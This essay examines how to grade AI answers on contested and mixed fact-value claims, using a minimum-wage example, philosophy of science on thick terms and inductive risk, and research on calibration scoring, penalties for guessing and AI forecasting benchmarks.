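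Others prefer a political criterion, under which the state should promote only answers that reasonable citizens could accept despite their different religions and philosophies. They worry that public schools have authority over children whose parents disagree with each other. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) replies that the reasons for this restriction support an unrestricted epistemic criterion instead, and that the restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself.

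AI researchers have mostly relied on actual disagreement to identify questions without consensus. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such questions. Where they had enough votes from human annotators, they generally kept a question only if no answer had received more than 70% of them. They describe all their questions as having multiple valid answers, but the collection includes both "Is it more enjoyable to listen to live music than recorded music?" and "Are there parallel universes?" The second question presumably has one right answer that nobody knows, so a model could sensibly give a probability only for that one.

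The choice of criterion can change what an AI system should answer. A model asked whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment in many states should treat the question as open under all three criteria, because people disagree about it, the evidence allows more than one reasonable view, and citizens' shared values don't determine how many jobs employers would cut. But if better studies settled the matter, the question would be closed under the epistemic criterion even if unions and employers kept arguing.

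The criteria give different results for another of the benchmark's questions, "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" The question is open if actual disagreement is enough to make it so. Under the epistemic criterion, it is closed if it is about whether everyone descends from a single couple who lived alone a few thousand years ago, since fossils and genetics rule that out. Under the political criterion, its status depends on whether reasonable citizens must accept established science or may reject it on religious grounds.

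A model guided by actual disagreement would give different answers in different countries when asked whether gay relationships are morally wrong. It would stay neutral where people were divided and side with the majority where nearly everyone agreed, even if that majority condemned gay people. Hand applied the epistemic criterion here and concluded that schools should teach that such relationships are not wrong, because the arguments against them fail. A model following the political criterion could defend equal legal rights as part of liberal democracy but would leave the question of private morality to the user.

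Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closest to the epistemic criterion, since it calls for reticence mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree. A grader checking whether Claude had followed it on gay relationships would have to decide whether a religious objection to them is reasonable. Hand thinks the arguments settle this, but many believers would answer that he has only rejected their standard of evidence.

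## Claims that mix facts and values

Even people who share a standard of evidence can disagree about a mixed claim, such as the harm claim about the 100 workers. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether researchers can study such claims objectively, and their proposals apply fairly directly to grading AI answers.

### What makes a claim mixed

The term "mixed claim" comes from the philosopher Anna Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* She calls a hypothesis mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation that researchers can test, and if the definition of at least one of the things it relates presupposes a value judgement. That judgement may be moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for a person. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can time a commute, but they have to decide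 what well-being is before they can measure it.

Psychologists work with three main accounts of well-being: having more pleasant than unpleasant emotions, being satisfied with one's life as a whole, and functioning well, which includes competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. The choice of account can change a study's conclusion. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Later research has disputed the finding about emotions. But if both findings held, "a high income improves well-being" would be true if well-being meant life satisfaction and false if it meant emotional balance, without any mistake in the data.

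Often nobody makes this choice deliberately. A researcher may use a questionnaire about life satisfaction simply because the founders of her field did. She then cannot identify people who complain constantly but whose lives are going well. Alexandrova warns that researchers may impose a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement. An economist at the UK Treasury told a colleague in government, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The writer of an answer key runs both risks. If she takes "hurt" to mean a fall in total pay, she imposes that meaning on every user, and she may believe she has only recorded a fact.

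Some ways of sorting claims leave no room for mixed ones. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) had an AI model classify the main claim of posts from an online debating forum in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* The model had to give each post exactly one label, and it labelled 28.0% as claims of fact, 44.7% as claims of value and 27.3% as claims about policy. Rough sorting may be good enough for a study of persuasion. But a grader who used the same labels would have to treat "minimum wage increases hurt low-paid workers" as either a factual claim or a value claim, and would ignore part of it either way.

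### Whether a thick term can be split

Philosophers disagree about whether a grader could separate the description in "hurt" from the evaluation and grade only the description. Bernard Williams, who introduced the label "thick" for such concepts in 1985, described them as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. For example, an act is selfish only if the person gives herself some priority over others, which depends on the facts, but calling the act selfish also usually implies a reason not to do it. "Bad" is a thin term because it evaluates an act while describing very little about it.

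Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, uses "cruel" as an example of a word that can both describe and evaluate. A parent who is told that a child's teacher is very cruel has heard a criticism of him, even if nobody adds that he is not a good man. A historian can also use the word to describe a king whose cruelties provoked a rebellion. The philosopher R. M. Hare seemed to favour splitting the word into a description, "causing to suffer deeply", and a judgement that this is wrong. Putnam objects that the description doesn't fit the right cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim feels no obvious pain. He adds that "suffering" is not a neutral word either, since it means more than pain.

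John McDowell argued more generally in 1981 that a thick term cannot be split into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases. If it could, an outsider could learn to apply the term to new cases without understanding the evaluation, which McDowell thought was impossible. Someone who could not imagine objecting to open displays of sexuality, for example, would struggle to predict which ones a strict community would call lewd.

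Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in 2009 that the descriptive and evaluative parts can be separate even if the description alone doesn't determine which cases the word applies to. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain features that make any distribution with them good. The word's meaning doesn't specify those features. An outsider who knows that "just" applies to distributions still can't tell which ones are just without a view about what makes a distribution good.

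This is a good answer to McDowell, but it doesn't help a grader much. By the same analysis, hurting workers means changing their circumstances in some way that is bad for them. A payroll clerk can list the changes, but somebody has to judge which ones are bad. A grader can replace "hurt" with a neutral description such as "lowered their yearly income", but she then has to defend the replacement, and she can't do that with payroll records.

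Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that the thick term "rude" applies to it. If "hurt" had a definition like that, the grader's problem would disappear. But the same reasoning would require anyone who accepts that something is an open sexual display to call it lewd, and therefore bad in some way, although many people see nothing wrong with such displays.

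### How much evidence is enough

Values can also affect a claim that contains no thick term. Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. This depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

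The required level of certainty can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Accepting is the cheaper option when

*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*).

Rudner gives no figures, but suppose that approving a toxic drug is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Approving a drug then requires at least 99% confidence that it is safe (99 ÷ 100). If shipping a defective batch of buckles is one and a half times as bad as scrapping a good one, shipping a batch requires at least 60% confidence that it is good (1.5 ÷ 2.5).

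The same calculation applies to the jobs claim. Suppose two city councillors agree there is a 70% probability that the last wage increase eliminated 500 jobs. One fears that if the council wrongly accepts the claim, it will take a pay rise away from thousands of people. She considers this four times as bad as wrongly rejecting the claim, so her threshold is 80% and she doesn't accept it. Her colleague considers the two mistakes equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he does. They have the same evidence and agree on the probability, but only he would mark the claim as established.

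Heather Douglas, who distinguished eight senses of objectivity, revived Rudner's argument in the 2000s. The probability needed to act on a claim can also be low. If ignoring a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% probability that a drug causes heart attacks is enough to act as if it does.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. On this view, an economist should tell both councillors "70%" and let them apply their own thresholds. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so must still decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.

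Rudner may be right about this, but a small error in a probability usually matters less than a wrong yes or no. If the economist should have reported 68%, both councillors would still have made the same decisions. Values could have more influence earlier, such as when she decides which studies to trust. Jeffrey's advice still suits AI systems well, because one model answers people for whom a mistake has very different consequences, and telling them all "yes" applies a single threshold to everyone.

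The advice doesn't solve the problem of mixed claims. Alexandrova treats inductive risk separately, because a mixed claim would depend on values even if nobody let values influence how much evidence they required. Someone's credence in the harm claim might reflect their doubts about values, but it would not come from the payroll data.

### Splitting the question into parts

Suppose one of the councillors, who has to vote on a further increase, asks a model whether the last one hurt the 100 workers. A grader could divide the question into parts: how many workers kept their jobs, what happened to their pay and hours, whether each change was bad for the worker concerned, and whether the gains outweigh the losses. The grader can check jobs, pay and hours against the payroll records, and can mark the model wrong if it reports ten lost jobs instead of three.

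Value judgements can reappear inside the factual parts. Alexandrova considers unemployment a partly normative concept, because defining it requires deciding when someone is out of work involuntarily. Suppose one of the three workers had planned to retire within months and decided not to look for another job. Whether the increase made her unemployed or just brought her retirement forward depends on how much choice she had, and what counts as a real choice is partly a question of values. Somebody also has to decide which facts to list, because jobs, pay and hours aren't all that matters to workers.

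Two models might report the jobs, pay and hours correctly but disagree about whether the increase hurt the workers. They would get the same marks for the factual parts. The grader can't grade the answer to the councillor's question without marking the conclusion, and that mark depends on how she weighs the 97 against the three.

### Making the answer conditional

A model can also state what it takes a word to mean, as in "If 'hurt' means lower yearly income, then the increase hurt these workers and not those." The philosopher Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel) proposed something similar for science in 1961. He wanted science to estimate how far something meets a given standard, but not to appraise it, which involves endorsing the standard. A doctor, for example, can estimate how well a patient meets a definition of health without endorsing the definition.

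Conditional answers can be precise. Before the wage increase, a worker with 30 hours a week at $12 earned $18,720 a year. If she loses her job and takes ten weeks to find another with the same hours at $15, she earns 42 × $450 = $18,900 that year. If "hurt" means lowering her yearly income, the increase did not hurt her. If her search takes eleven weeks, she earns $18,450, so it did. A grader can check this arithmetic, but yearly income doesn't measure the missed rent and borrowing that ten weeks without pay can lead to.

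If all three workers find new jobs after ten weeks, the answer for the whole group depends on which meaning the model chooses:

| If "the increase hurt the 100 workers" means that ... | the answer is |
|---|---|
| their total pay for the year fell | No |
| at least one of them earned less that year | No |
| at least one of them went a month without pay | Yes |

Each of these conditional answers is correct, but a councillor deciding how to vote still has to choose between them. Alexandrova considers and rejects three ways a follower of Nagel could choose. Researchers could adopt the meaning the community uses, but its members disagree. They could report results for every meaning, but there are too many, and leaving some out requires judging which are plausible. Or they could let moral philosophers or elected officials decide.

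She objects to the last option because it wastes what researchers know. Developmental psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions. Their value judgement rests partly on facts that a philosopher might not know. Similarly, an economist who had followed laid-off workers for years might have learned that even ten weeks out of work can do lasting damage, and so might reject yearly income as a measure of harm.

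Alexandrova is writing about science, where many people have to rely on one published definition. In a conversation, a model can instead ask the councillor what she cares about and base its answer on that. This works well if she knows, but if she asked because she was unsure which losses should count, it leaves her question unanswered.

Sometimes the choice of meaning doesn't change the answer. Alexandrova advises researchers to state their value assumptions and then check whether the result holds under all the main alternatives. If the increase had put all 100 people out of work for a year, the answer in every row of the table would have been "yes". A grader could then mark "yes" as correct without deciding what "hurt" means. This is probably the best result available for a mixed claim, and it is easy to miss if one assumes that every claim with a value-laden word is a matter of opinion.

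Where the result does depend on the meaning, Alexandrova would consult the people concerned. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public to comment on proposed measures of national well-being. Its final measure combined subjective items, such as life satisfaction, with objective ones, such as life expectancy. She would go further by having researchers, officials and a representative sample of those affected discuss the options together. For an answer key on minimum wages, a panel of low-paid workers, employers and economists could choose the meaning of "hurt". She admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. A well-run panel would give people a reason to trust the key, but another panel might choose differently, and the procedure couldn't determine which was right.

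### Attributing the claim

A model can attribute a mixed claim to the people who make it instead of asserting it, as in "Economists who put the worst-off first say that the increase hurt these workers." Wikipedia requires its editors to treat opinions this way. The grader then only needs to check what the economists said.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to nearly all of an AI system's training data. The proposed system would estimate the probability that a statement is true. The paper calls it disinterested because its training would never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world. Before training, a separate process would sort the source material. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter as facts. Most other text would enter as communication acts, records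 that a certain person made a certain claim, with details such as the date. "Torture is wrong" would become "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'". People who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that this record is either true or false.

A system that learned only from such records might just predict what people say. The design therefore adds a hidden variable for each claim, which represents whether the claim is true. The system has to give these variables probabilities that help explain all the evidence. Suppose the data contain payroll records, entered as facts, and statements by several economists that an increase eliminated 500 jobs. The loss of those jobs would help explain both the records and the statements, so the probability that the claim is true should rise. The system would not have to accept the majority view, because competing theories would gain or lose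 probability according to how well they fit the direct observations.

The outcome for the harm claim is less clear. The payroll records are the same whether or not the gains of the 97 outweigh the losses of the three. An economist's concern for the worst-off may explain why she says the increase hurt the workers, without any further fact about harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their system has "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", and restrict their argument for its accuracy to claims with a determinate truth value.

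That restriction is sensible, but someone has to decide whether "the increase hurt low-paid workers" is such a claim. The paper lists requirements for the process that would sort the text but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The system is still a proposal, so no results yet show how it would handle a sentence about both payrolls and fairness.

A councillor who receives an attributed answer learns who holds which view but not which view to act on, and the model's choice of sources can influence her. Attribution also works badly for the factual part of the question. "Some economists say that the increase eliminated 500 jobs" remains true even if the increase eliminated none, so a grader who accepts attributed answers everywhere doesn't test whether the model is right about jobs.

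### When a model chooses a meaning without saying so

A model that splits a question, answers conditionally or names its sources at least lets the user see that "hurt" has more than one meaning, but many answers don't show this. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what such words should mean. In 2023, for example, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model hides this. An employer who asks which applicant is the most "qualified" may also get a name without learning that the model gave more weight to productivity than to teamwork.

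Gur-Arieh and colleagues call one of the resulting harms normative smuggling, in which the model's value judgement replaces the user's and the answer looks like a neutral finding. If a model gave the councillor the answer "No, because total pay rose", the arithmetic would be correct. But the answer would treat total pay as what matters without leaving that choice to her, and she might not notice.

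AI judges have the same problem when they apply written principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which a panel of AI judges applied rules that Anthropic had written for its models. The judges disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues saw this as inconsistency and suggested refining the rules or making the judges interpret them uniformly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the judges disagreed because the phrase has several reasonable meanings. They add that agreement might have been more worrying, because it would have hidden that there was a choice to make.

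The 85% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because judges can also disagree when some of them misapply a rule. But the worry about agreement is justified. If a model and its AI judge both take "hurt" to mean a fall in total pay, the judge will mark the model's "no" as correct every time. More judges who read the word the same way would make the grade look more reliable without testing that reading.

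Gur-Arieh and colleagues do not measure how often models do this, and they accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. Asking for a definition of "hurt" before every answer would be tiresome. A model could instead reply, "Not if you go by total pay, which rose, but three people lost their jobs." A rubric could award a point for stating the meaning used, and a grader could check that without deciding how to weigh the three workers against the 97.

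## Calibration where the answer eventually becomes known

An AI system that follows Richard Jeffrey's advice to scientists states a probability and lets each user decide what to do with it. It might give a 70% probability to the claim that a wage increase eliminated 500 jobs in a city. A grader can't mark that answer right or wrong even if the truth becomes known, because claims with a probability of 70% sometimes turn out false. But she can collect a hundred claims to which the system gave 70% and count how many were true. If about 70 were, and its other probabilities match the results equally well, the system is calibrated.

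### How to score a probability

Suppose a model forecasts whether fast-food employment will fall over the next year in each of ten counties. It gives a probability of 80% for five counties and 40% for the other five. A year later, employment has fallen in four of the 80% counties and one of the 40% counties.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and, for each group, finds the gap between the average probability and the share that came true. She averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The 80% counties have no gap. The 40% counties have a gap of 0.2, because one forecast in five came true. The ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

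Each forecast gets its own Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The model's average is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.36 + 4 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.18.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It averages 0.55 here. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. If she gives it 100%, her Brier score is 1, but her logarithmic score is infinite.

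Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real credence. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose her credence is *p* and she states *q*. She expects the event to happen with probability *p*, so her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her choice of *q* affects only the term (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Some reasonable-looking formulas reward exaggeration instead. If the grader used the absolute difference between *q* and *a* rather than its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

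### Calibrated but uninformative

A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts. Within each group of forecasts with the same stated probability, let *f* be that probability and *o* the share that came true. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Then

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*),

where larger groups again count for more. The average of (*f* − *o*)² measures poor calibration. The average of (*o* − *b*)², called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The remaining term depends only on the events. For the ten counties, the base rate is 0.5, and the score is 0.02 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.18.

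Suppose a rival gives 50% for every county. Half the events happened, so the rival is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its resolution is also 0, and its Brier score is 0.25. It beats the model on ECE, although its forecasts don't distinguish one county from another.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, got the same result in a simulation. A forecaster that always stated the base rate of 50% had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.50, no better than a coin toss. Another simulated forecaster based its confidence only on how hard each question was, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

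A developer who graded only calibration could therefore end up with a model that replies "50%" to every disputed yes-or-no question. The model would look fair to both sides, and it would be perfectly calibrated if the correct answer were "yes" half the time.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests don't ask for a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading teaches models to bluff. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

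"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test that asked a leading open model of the time for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth used a graded rubric that might still score "I don't know" below an answer containing invented facts.

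Their remedy is to announce a penalty as part of each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at the 50% threshold and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 at the 75% threshold. At 90% it can expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it should say that it doesn't know.

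The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a bold model answers all 100 questions and gets 90 right, while a cautious one answers 60, all correctly, and declines the other 40. Ordinary grading gives the bold model 90 points and the cautious one 60. With a 75% threshold, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the bold model scores 90 − 30 = 60 and the two tie. With a 90% threshold, each wrong answer loses 9 points, so the bold model scores 90 − 90 = 0 and falls behind the cautious one, which still has 60.

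Choosing the threshold is like Rudner's calculation of how much evidence is enough. The councillor thought that wrongly accepting the jobs claim was four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, which gives a threshold of 80% and a penalty of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They argue that even arbitrary thresholds allow objective grading if the instructions state them. One model can be best at every stated threshold, but when the penalty is hidden, the best behaviour depends on a number the model hasn't been given.

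This change would probably help on questions with an answer key, and it is simple to add to existing tests. But a grader can deduct points for wrong answers only if she knows which answers are wrong. The method also discards information on hard questions. With a threshold of 75%, a model that gives the jobs claim a 60% probability and one that gives it 30% must both answer "I don't know", although a councillor would want to know the difference.

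### Training with a calibration reward

Developers can also build a scoring rule into training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward on tasks with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which again favours guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence *q* after each answer and changed the reward to

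reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If a model gives an answer that has probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best to give its most likely answer with an accurate confidence. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. With the logarithmic score, a deliberate error can earn more than an honest answer. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right could expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 for stating it honestly, but would still earn 0 for a deliberate error at 0% confidence.

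Damani and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37, while training with the calibration reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. When they told a model with ordinary training to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

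Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward written differently (2*q* − *q*² for a right answer, −*q*² for a wrong one). ECE on their factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model still got most of the questions wrong, but the share of its errors that they class as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

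### Problems that later work found

Other researchers have found that the calibration reward can reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a conflict during training. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence. When a model is overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence, so the two goals conflict. The proof that the most likely answer earns the highest reward still holds, because it describes the best possible end point of training, while the conflict affects how training gets there.

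Ma and colleagues respond by rewarding the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the words that state the confidence only for calibration. They also have the model attempt each question several times and use the share of right answers as a steadier target for its confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method cut an 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. The model's accuracy was as high as with ordinary training and 4.3% higher than with the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

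Another problem is that models rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models and found that each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, including the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that never states 20% can't learn that 20% would have received a higher reward. In their experiment, the calibration reward lowered the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model but did not make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

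They fixed much of this by first training the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence. The target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.8 for its right answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones. Across 16 benchmarks, this preparation improved all five of the reinforcement learning methods they tested, and accuracy stayed similar.

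All these methods need an answer key, since *a* has to be 1 or 0. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, add that researchers often don't say how they decide that an answer is correct, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. A model is calibrated to whatever key its graders use. If the key for questions about minimum wages recorded the majority opinion of economists in 1978, a well-trained model's "90%" would mean a 90% chance of matching that opinion.

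### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting questions largely avoid this difficulty. When a model answers one, nobody knows the outcome and informed people may disagree about it, but the outcome later provides the correct answer, so no annotator has to write one. These questions are the closest to contested ones among all those that eventually have an answer.

AI systems have become very good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. Superforecasters did better, at 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely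 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, has several models research each question and combines their forecasts.

Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The comparison since then relies on statistical extrapolation, which the Institute itself says becomes less reliable over time.

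Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Together with ForecastBench, this is strong evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

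It is less clear how much of that skill is the systems' own. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters receive the current market price for these. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price. Nobody had reliably done better than copying, although Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came close. Contested questions usually have no price to copy, because a market needs an agreed way to decide who won.

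Tests on past events are weaker evidence, because a model may already have information about the outcome. Telling it to ignore that information doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to do so had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that didn't have the information.

### Would calibration carry over to contested questions?

The main hope for contested questions is that calibration is a general skill. A developer could train a model on thousands of questions whose answers become known, confirm that claims it gives a 70% probability turn out true 70% of the time, and then trust it when it gives the jobs claim a 70% probability. People reason similarly when they trust a doctor on an unusual case because of her record on common ones.

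Some evidence suggests that the gains from training on questions with known answers extend to other questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model on resolved events with the logarithmic score, and the improvement carried over to 293 questions that Metaculus had written independently. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on forecasting questions from the news also became better calibrated on other kinds of task.

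The calibration reward has a similar but incomplete effect. The table gives the ECE of models on the kind of task they trained on and on unfamiliar tasks, such as trivia or science questions for a model trained on mathematics. The results for two of the models come from *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026). *RL-ARC* also tests its own method, which asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and penalises confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

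| Model and training tasks | Training method | ECE, familiar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-paragraph questions (Damani and colleagues) | Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| | Calibration reward | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.50 |
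| | Calibration reward | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| | Lee and Lee's method | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| | Calibration reward | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | Lee and Lee's method | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration reward roughly halves the calibration error that ordinary training leaves, so part of the skill carries over. But an ECE of about 0.2 is still large. For example, it could mean that only 60% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar tasks the model's probabilities for mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1, an inconsistency that a grader can detect without an answer key. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

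Calibration may not carry over even from one set of forecasting questions to another. Developers often correct a model's probabilities by comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes. If its 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time, the correction lowers 90% to 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one such correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard corrections made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from a different platform, Kalshi. The paper's own method, in which a small separate model estimates a range of plausible probabilities, still worked on those questions.

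Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on one topic. Suppose a model puts 1,000 claims at 70%. Of these, 900 are about sport, elections and share prices, and 657 of them turn out true. The other 100 are about economic policy, and only 43 turn out true. The total is 700, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident about economic policy. A grader can discover this by checking the topic separately, but only if enough claims about it resolve, which doesn't happen with contested questions.

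The questions that resolve also differ from contested ones because they usually concern events that will happen soon, and an official record or a news report settles them. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* acknowledges a bias from drawing all its questions from the news. It also leaves out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, but a question about minimum wages normally needs a long answer.

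The jobs claim also requires a different kind of knowledge. A model might forecast next year's fast-food employment very accurately by continuing the recent trend. This doesn't require estimating how many jobs there would have been without the wage increase, the number the two teams of economists disagree about. An excellent forecasting record would not show whether the model had that number right. A developer could instead ask the model to predict the next study's estimate, which will eventually be known, but this would test whether the model can predict economists' estimates, and the study might repeat the flaws of earlier ones.

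A tournament among people shows that a forecasting record can settle little. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters spent four months in 2022 discussing threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

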